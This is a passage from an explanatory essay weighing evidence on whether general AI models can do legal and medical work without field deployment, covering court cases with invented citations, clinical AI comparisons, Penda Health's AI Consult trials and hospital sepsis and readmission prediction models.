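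Both o1-preview and Vincent significantly improved quality, which GPT-4 had not done consistently. Best of AI, a news aggregator, reports that o1-preview raised quality by 10% to 28%. It reports productivity gains of 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent, and mentions uneven accuracy in legal research and weaker results on transactional work. If those figures are right, a general model sped up legal work about as much as a product built for lawyers, which is good evidence for the weak version of the claim.

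*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by one of the trial's authors, argues that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That's a sensible test for a firm deciding whether to buy, but it's less informative about whether the model could do the job without the person. The students decided what to keep from the model's output. They also started with a clear assignment and a set of facts, and no client or judge would rely on the result.

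### Invented cases in real courts

In June 2023, a federal court in New York decided *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had relied on ten cases invented by ChatGPT. The decision is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented or distorted material from AI.

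Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By early May 2026, Charlotin had 1,398. Vaquill AI, a software vendor that checked the database in October, found 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day in both periods, though some additions may be newly found older cases.

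These counts have no denominator, because the database leaves out filings that people prepared with AI and got right, and lawyers rarely disclose that they used it. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the share with invented cases halved, the database would grow at the same rate. It would grow faster if judges and opposing lawyers became better at noticing invented cases. So we can't tell from the count whether the tools are improving, or whether lawyers with AI make more mistakes than lawyers without it.

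The list can show that false citations have continued for three years after a case that made headlines. Its total is a minimum because it includes only those that a court noticed. It also gives some idea of who is responsible. Of the 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. People representing themselves may lack the legal database and the training in how to check a case that lawyers normally have.

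Three of the other four entries involved judges or an arbitrator. In one, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order and suspended a lawyer from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI, so whichever of them introduced the invented cases, the other did not stop them.

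### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Defenders of general training can fairly reply that most of this evidence describes old software. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, and o1-preview dates from the same year. Current models are much stronger, and many can search, read what they find and search again. A model that opens the Nebraska decision has a good chance of detecting that the decision never mentions the Supreme Court case it supposedly reversed. The improvement from Choi's trial to the later one also suggests that a better model can raise the quality of legal work without first being deployed at a law firm.

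The best test would be to ask the current products new questions of the same kind. Magesh and colleagues planned to release the original questions, so later models may have trained on them.

The court cases are a weaker check. Only four of those 50 entries name a tool, and three name products from legal publishers. In April 2026, courts fined two lawyers $2,500 each over filings that contained invented cases, seven in one and three in the other. The database lists the tool as LexisNexis in one case and LexisNexis's Protégé assistant in the other. A court fined a third lawyer, whose tool is listed as CoCounsel, $1,001 and ordered four hours of training. Three cases can't establish an error rate, and a lawyer in trouble has a reason to blame a reputable product. But if the listings are right, a library and a newer model were not enough to keep invented cases out of court filings.

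Suppose a brief contains 20 citations and a model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. About a third of briefs will then contain at least one error. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, the figure falls to about 4%. A firm that files 100 briefs a year without checking them would still submit about four with a bad citation. Lawyers may also check less carefully once most briefs turn out to be clean.

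A wrong citation reaches a judge only when the model makes the error and the person who files the document doesn't catch it. Better models and better search reduce the model's errors. Part of the checking is also easy to automate, since software can look up whether a case exists, and Charlotin offers a program that checks references. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes legal skill, which models are gaining. Whether the argument is worth making depends on what the client wants.

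Lawyers remain responsible for the work they do with AI. Most American states have professional rules that require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the help they use. According to the UNC Law Library, one state's amended court rules now require filings to include a verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A better model makes that verification less risky but doesn't remove the need for someone to provide it.

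A firm that wants to check less could measure its model's error rate, which the public database can't provide because it lacks the total number of citations. The firm could log every citation the model produces and check a random sample. If it checked 300 and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. This trust would be earned mostly from the model's record at the firm. Building that record might take a few weeks rather than years, but it would cover only one version of the model.

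### One question, from interview to filing

One of the questions that Magesh and colleagues wrote is whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the Sixth Circuit to accommodate a disability that makes it hard to commute. The Sixth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers Ohio and three other states. Suppose a woman in Ohio with such a disability goes to a small law firm. Her employer has refused to let her start later, when the buses are less crowded, and she wants to sue.

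First, somebody has to interview her. She talks mostly about how rude her manager was. A good lawyer asks what she requested, whether she put it in writing, and whether other staff start late. Asking these questions takes skill, but a model could ask them too, since broad training has probably taught it most of them. It may be harder for the model to notice that she hesitates when the lawyer asks about her previous job. She also turns out to want to keep her current job, which makes a lawsuit less attractive. She hadn't told anybody this, so it wasn't recorded anywhere.

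The research comes next, and it mainly requires knowledge. Appeals courts may answer the same question differently, so the model has to use cases from the right circuit and check that no later decision has overturned them. Law has an advantage over the two hospitals with different warning thresholds, because courts publish their local rules. Once the model knows that the case is in Ohio, it can look up most of what it needs.

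Reading the cases takes skill, because the model has to separate what each court decided from what the parties argued. The 2024 tools often failed to do this. An associate who has made that mistake in front of a partner tends to remember it. A model can learn to avoid it through training if its developers have collected enough examples of the error.

The memo must then recommend a course of action, which requires local knowledge. The partner knows that this employer's lawyers usually settle after a firm letter, and that the likely judge dislikes long briefs. A model might find some of this in the firm's old files if the firm allowed access. Only the partner knows the rest, so the model would have to request it. If the memo answers the legal question perfectly but recommends suing immediately, the client could lose the job she wanted to keep.

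Suppose the letter fails and the client decides to sue. The partner has to sign the complaint, and how much she checks first depends on how much trust the drafter has earned. If an associate whose work has held up for three years drafted it, she might read it once and look up a few of the citations. If a model the firm installed last week drafted it, she should look up all of them, even if the model is the better researcher. A month later, the judge asks for evidence about the bus route that nobody had thought to collect. The partner will remember to ask for it next time, but the lesson will reach the model only if somebody adds it to the firm's files or the vendor trains on it.

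## From medical exams to patients and clinicians

Doctors, like lawyers, take a licensing exam before they practise, and general AI models now answer nearly all the questions in such exams correctly. In medicine, researchers have also tested how well AI models work with members of the public, clinic patients and busy staff.

### General models against tools made for doctors

If medicine needed its own AI, products made for doctors should answer doctors' questions better than general models do. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two widely used clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both products are also built on language models. Their makers add medical training, a search of medical literature, or both, but don't publish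 the details.

The first test was 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The second test used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, which includes physicians' criteria for a good answer. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.

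The *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with the study contains some serious objections. Both sets of questions are public, so the general models may have trained on them. In the first draft, an OpenAI model graded the answers to OpenAI's own benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. One reviewer complained that two products and three models were too few to support conclusions about whole categories. The reviewer also noted that the researchers typed questions into the clinical products' websites but reached the general models through programming interfaces, which may handle length and hidden instructions differently.

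In response, the researchers dropped the statistics that compared categories and replaced the single grader with a panel of the same three general models they were testing. More usefully, they added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT while caring for patients. These questions had never been public. Twelve physicians scored the answers from one to four without knowing which system wrote them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Even Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, scored higher than the last two, at 3.27. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful advice or invented facts. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, and Vishwanath and colleagues inferred that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

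*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the study appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the group, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal required. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, considered its use of real questions one of its most compelling parts. She also thought that physicians' ratings would favour general models because they write more fluently.

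The same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the rest about equal. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and it came first on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only about 1% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it.

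In each study, the questions had been written for the kind of system that won. NYU's clinicians wrote theirs for GPT, and OpenEvidence's users wrote theirs for OpenEvidence. People probably learn what a tool is good at and ask accordingly. A company can also learn from its users, and Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a specific group of users. When they used HealthBench questions instead, OpenEvidence's margin of wins over losses on accuracy fell from 25 to 14 percentage points. This fits the idea that part of the lead came from the company adapting OpenEvidence to its users, which would be a case of Rosenberg's learning by using. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing what the company changed.

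Neither study supports the view that an AI needs years of deployment in medicine before it can answer doctors' questions. General models did better than their rival in one study and moderately worse in the other, which used questions from the rival's customers. These models have had some exposure to medicine, though. One of Vishwanath's reviewers thought it very likely that OpenAI had used its inside knowledge of HealthBench when it developed later models.

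### Records from a real emergency department

Diagnosing a new patient is harder than answering a doctor's question, because the doctor has already decided what matters. In April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study in *Science* of how well new patients could be diagnosed by o1-preview, the general OpenAI model that also improved law students' work in Schwarcz's trial. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis*, the team ran six experiments on standardised and real cases and compared the model's performance with that of hundreds of doctors.

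The real cases came from Beth Israel's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains that the researchers evaluated the diagnoses at three points, from triage, when staff first assess a patient, to admission. Physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing where each one came from. At triage, epocrates reports, the model gave the right diagnosis or something close to it in 67.1% of the 76 cases (51 patients), compared with 50.0% to 55.3% (38 to 42 patients) for attending physicians. The gap was widest at this stage, when the least information was available.

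Smithsonian Magazine points out that AI had previously done well only on curated case studies, whereas these were unpolished hospital records. This is evidence that o1-preview has skill as well as knowledge, and it didn't gain that skill by working in a hospital. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones have probably extended the lead.

But the model worked only from text that hospital staff had written after talking to the patient, taking measurements and choosing what seemed relevant. Its input therefore already depended on the field experience of doctors and nurses. Brodeur and colleagues called for prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of their care, to test whether such a model is safe and useful in practice.

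### Members of the public describe the symptoms

When no clinician writes the notes, the model depends on what its user tells it. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes a study by Bean, Mahdi and colleagues of 1,298 people in the UK. The study used ten medical scenarios, involving conditions such as anaemia and gallstones. Participants had to identify what was wrong and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing their own doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

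Alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. On both measures, people with a model did no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed, but the problems could compound. The person has to mention the symptoms that matter, the model has to name the condition, and the person has to pick it out from everything else the model wrote. If these steps succeeded 70%, 80% and 60% of the time, the person would end up with the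 right condition in only about a third of cases, even though each step succeeds more often than not. A model with more medical knowledge would improve only the second step, unless it also asked better questions and gave clearer answers.

Testing a model alone leaves out the first and last steps, because the researchers supply the whole scenario and read the answer themselves. Tests with simulated patients, played by a second language model, also failed to predict the result, probably because a simulated patient has a written description of its illness and answers in clear, complete sentences. A person with gallstones might mention stomach pain but leave out the heavy dinner before it, because he doesn't realise that it matters. Similarly, the factory staff in von Hippel and Tyre's study knew about their yellow circuit boards but didn't mention them, because they didn't realise that the boards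 mattered.

The participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have, and real patients may describe their own symptoms better. The three models came out in 2024, and newer ones may elicit more from their users. But this kind of failure would be hard to discover from medical text alone. The researchers found it by watching people use the models, and they recommend designing tools that support users better.

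### A model that conducts the interview

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) leads the conversation. In earlier studies with trained actors as patients, it did about as well as primary care doctors, and better in some respects. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tested it with 100 real patients at a Beth Israel primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat over a video call, ready to stop it.

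AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, without medical fine-tuning. The developers gave it prompts that divided the conversation into stages, starting with questions about the main complaint and the patient's history. It kept a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and used these to choose the next question. Before giving any assessment, it restated the patient's account and invited corrections. This addresses much of what went wrong in Bean's conversations, since the patient no longer has to guess which details are important. The developers refined the prompts with extensive feedback from clinicians and with practice conversations between AMIE and simulated patients.

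Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the right diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of them, and its first choice was right for 55. These figures aren't comparable with Bean's 34.5%, because Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded. About half of the final diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test, and AMIE did somewhat better on those than on the ones a test had confirmed.

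Physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses similar in quality and found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was a little unequal because the clinicians could examine the patient and had usually had the chance to read AMIE's chat and its list of diagnoses, while AMIE had only the chat.

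The clinicians' advantage seems to come from local knowledge. A doctor at the practice knows which tests she can get done that afternoon and which specialist has a three-month wait, and AMIE had no obvious way to find out. It may also have recommended extra tests because it couldn't examine patients. If local knowledge is the reason, adding a page of notes about the clinic to AMIE's prompt might narrow the gap, and this would be easy to test.

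The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three, once because AMIE had described a patient's past operation as an upcoming one. Real use also revealed problems that actors would have been unlikely to reveal. Two people wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, and the researchers had to exclude them because their real concerns involved pregnancy or mental health. After 50 patients, AMIE had become so slow that the team moved it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model they expected to be only slightly worse.

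This study is good evidence for the weak version of the claim. Clinicians helped improve the prompts, but nobody retrained the model on patients, and it produced useful lists of diagnoses from the start. The study doesn't show that AMIE could work unattended. A doctor supervised every chat, and the patients all spoke English, had a computer and had complaints that staff had already judged not to be emergencies. There was also no comparison group without AMIE, so the study can't show whether AMIE improved care.

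### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, provides the best account of what has to change when a model goes into daily use. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to a general OpenAI model and returns advice about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool over 39,849 visits in early 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and its authors came from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County.

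In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses good or excellent, and found none harmful, so the model could already supply most of the knowledge the job required. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice that was easy to act on.

So Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background, with the clinician still making every decision. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered advice that she could open or ignore, and a red pop-up required her to acknowledge a serious problem before continuing.

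Getting the timing right took several attempts. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda then moved the check to when the clinician finished typing in a section of the record. However, dismissing a red alert could set off a check of the next section while the clinician was still writing it, which produced another alert. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, clinicians sat waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

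Penda also had to adjust the alert levels. The model initially raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out, but filling them all would have changed how Penda's staff worked too drastically. Penda added examples to the prompt to show which omissions were serious. After clinicians started using the tool with patients, their feedback led Penda to stop it from requesting tests that the clinics didn't have. Staff who watched the clinicians at work found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, a problem nobody had seen in testing. Penda rewrote the software so that advice arrived in under three seconds on average.

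Even then, clinicians ignored many red alerts. Penda had randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool, and ran it silently for the others, logging the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. In March, Penda started a campaign in which respected colleagues explained the tool, managers coached people individually, and each clinician learned how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. Penda also asked staff to write their notes during the visit, since some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicine. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

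Independent physicians checked a sample of the notes for errors without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often they found errors by clinicians with the tool than by those without it.

| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Ordering tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
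| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

The model was GPT-4o in both periods, and nobody fine-tuned it. If the improvement is real, it came from changes to the prompts and software and from new habits among the staff. These overlapped, so the study can't separate their effects. The estimates are also rough. The first month's figures for diagnosis and treatment are compatible with no effect, and their ranges overlap with those for the later period.

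Clinicians may have learned medicine from the tool too. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, and barely changed in the group without it. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool could point them out. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts.

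OpenAI concluded in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." OpenAI sells models, so it has an obvious reason to say this, but Penda's choices support the claim. Penda valued speed above the stronger reasoning of slower models because late advice was no use to a clinician who had already moved on.

Penda was also unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017, and earlier automatic reminders, together with other efforts to improve quality, had raised its adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic that still used paper would probably have needed much longer to reach the same point.

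### Whether patients did better

Korom and colleagues couldn't show that fewer errors in the notes led to healthier patients. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients hadn't answered the follow-up call. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients who died might have survived if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts. In one case, the clinician ignored several red alerts.

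Four days after that study ended, a mostly different team, including three of its Penda authors, began a randomized trial at all 16 clinics, funded by the Gates Foundation. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI assistance and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). According to ReachMD, the tool was AI Consult 2.0, and the control group used the same record system with the tool switched off. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms.

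Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted estimate.

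Failures were too rare for the trial to settle the question. If the tool prevented one failure in ten, the AI group would have had about 85 failures compared with the control group's 94, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it sees that many patients within months, but finding out what happened to them all would be harder.

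Mateen's co-author Alastair Denniston gives another reason in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so a better decision often makes little difference to how they feel two weeks later. A better decision can still matter a great deal to a few of them. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have sent him home without the alert.

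The trial did find better notes. A panel of Kenyan physicians was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. But the researchers found no improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure or malnutrition in children. A tool that flags gaps in notes tends to make the notes fuller, so part of the improvement in both Penda studies may be in the notes rather than the care.

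The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. It judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases. More than a year after Penda introduced the first version, the model's advice was usually sound, and the main problem was still how staff used it. Requiring clinicians to follow every alert would be a poor solution, though, because about one alert in 25 would lead them towards worse care.

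Penda designed AI Consult so that it could replace GPT-4o with another model. It would keep much of what it learned, including when to check the notes, the green tick and the habit of writing during the visit. It would need to test the alert levels again, because another model may respond differently to the same prompt, and the review of 1,000 alerts would apply only to the old model. Another clinic network could copy the software, but it would need its own treatment guidelines and a list of the tests it can do, and it would have to persuade its staff to act on the alerts.

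## Hospital prediction tools moved from one hospital to another

AI Consult gives advice in words, but hospitals have long used simpler software that estimates a patient's risk of a bad outcome from their medical record. Companies sell the same tool to hundreds of hospitals with different patients and practices. Researchers can compare its predictions with what happened at each hospital, which gives unusually precise evidence about local calibration.

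### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to catch it before the signs are obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

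Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, which means a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic's internal tests had given better results.

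Epic's model was a penalized logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient, and it used the same weights at every hospital. It had no broad pretraining, so its failure is not evidence against general training. The failure does show what can happen when hospitals install a tool without fitting it to their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the model.

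Moving the model may not explain all of this. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's suspicion. The model would have had this flaw at every hospital.

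### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a tool ranks patients by risk. Statistical calibration, which is narrower than local calibration, is how closely the predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it predicts have a 10% risk of sepsis will develop it.

A tool can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. If Epic halved every risk its tool reported, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but all the risks would be wrong. A tool that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be well calibrated but useless for deciding whom to examine first. A hospital with records of its own outcomes can often correct the calibration by rescaling the risks. Poor discrimination is harder to fix because the tool needs a better model or better inputs.

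Even if a tool discriminates equally well at every hospital, the quality of its alerts will differ between hospitals. Suppose a tool catches 60% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of the others (its specificity). Sepsis develops in 7% of patients at Hospital A, which treats very sick patients, and in 2% at Hospital B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
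| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| True alerts | 420 | 120 |
| False alerts | 930 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 31% | 11% |

If p is the share of patients with sepsis, the general formula is

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Nearly one in three alerts is true at A, compared with one in nine at B, so nurses at B may reasonably start to ignore the alerts. The AUROC could be identical at both hospitals, so a vendor could quote it honestly to B without revealing this difference. B could alert only at higher scores, which would reduce false alerts but miss more cases. Whether that is better depends partly on how many nurses B has to respond.

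### The same model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of one formula, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each fine-tuned it first. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

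| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The scores differ widely between hospitals, even after fine-tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody would have noticed without checking local outcomes.

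MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, yet its alerts were correct more often than Michigan's. Specificity also varies between hospitals, although the two-hospital example held it fixed. Michigan's and Oregon's data came from large referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated conditions and tend to develop sepsis later in their stay, when it is harder to predict.

The second version also depends on hospital routine, because it can't give reliable scores in the first hour until a blood count comes back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, compared with 10% at Emory. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, so the same software can leave more patients without reliable scores at one site than at another.

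The second version beat the first at all four systems, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its performance also roughly matched Epic's own figures this time, which were 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. The improvement may not be due to local fine-tuning alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier complaints about its method. All four systems fine-tuned the second version, so Wong and colleagues couldn't measure how well it works without local records.

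Even with the fine-tuned model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

### Local training at NYU Langone

Researchers at NYU Langone, where Oermann's group compared general and clinical AI, have tested local training more directly. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues built NYUTron, a language model with 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They pretrained it to fill in hidden words in 7.25 million notes from the system's four hospitals. They then fine-tuned it separately for five tasks: predicting death in hospital, length of stay, readmission within 30 days,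 and refusal of the insurance claim, and estimating the burden of other illnesses.

NYUTron's AUROC ranged from 0.79 for length of stay to 0.95 for deaths. On the four prediction tasks, it beat conventional models by 0.05 to 0.15. Pretraining also greatly reduced the number of cases needed for fine-tuning. To reach an AUROC of about 0.75 on readmissions, NYUTron needed 10,000 past cases with known outcomes, while a model with no pretraining needed 100,000. Cotra guessed at a thousandfold reduction of this kind for lawyers. The measured reduction here was tenfold, and it came from pretraining on hospital notes. Models of the period that had learned from the web and medical publications did about as well as the one with no pretraining.

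The team also moved the model between two NYU hospitals, one in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. Pretraining on notes from all the hospitals worked best at both. But at each one, fine-tuning on its own patients worked better than fine-tuning on the other's, even though both hospitals are in the same organization and city.

A tool can also perform worse on later patients, much as it can at a new hospital. On readmissions, NYUTron scored 0.84 on patients from the same years as its training data and 0.80 on patients from the following months. When it ran live in early 2022, it scored 0.79. It caught 82% of the patients who came back within 30 days, but only 21% of the patients it flagged came back. By those figures, it flagged about 13,000 of 29,286 discharges, or 45%. Six physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had caught and judged 27 preventable, so perhaps one flag in 18 identified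 a preventable readmission.

### General models on the same five tasks

NYUTron predates the large general models that are supposed to make such work unnecessary. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models, without any task-specific training, with Lang1, a new family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The team pretrained the Lang1 models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU's clinical notes mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. All the test cases came from 2024, after the period the pretraining data covered.

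| Model | Training for the task | Average AUROC | Range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters | None | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | Lightly fine-tuned | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| Lang1, 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |

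A fine-tuned Llama model did about as well as an untuned model 671 times its size. DeepSeek R1's average also depends heavily on one task, predicting deaths, where it scored 0.942, almost as well as Lang1. It scored no higher than 0.711 on any other task. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the signs of approaching death are well described in medical publications, which general models were trained on. Whether an insurer will refuse a claim depends more on the insurer and on how the hospital fills in its forms. In the paper's first version, Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025) reported that Lang1's lead over the best untuned model was largest when predicting refused claims, at 0.24.

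The same group had found that general models answered doctors' questions better than products built for doctors. The two results are compatible, because published knowledge is enough to answer most questions but apparently not to predict who will be readmitted to NYU.

Pretraining on NYU's notes wasn't enough either. Lang1 got steadily better at reading comprehension as pretraining went on, but before fine-tuning its predictions stayed near or below chance. One likely reason is that doctors write discharge notes before anyone knows whether the patient will come back, so learning to predict the words in those notes doesn't train a model to predict readmission. For that, it needs notes paired with outcomes, which the hospital's archive contains.

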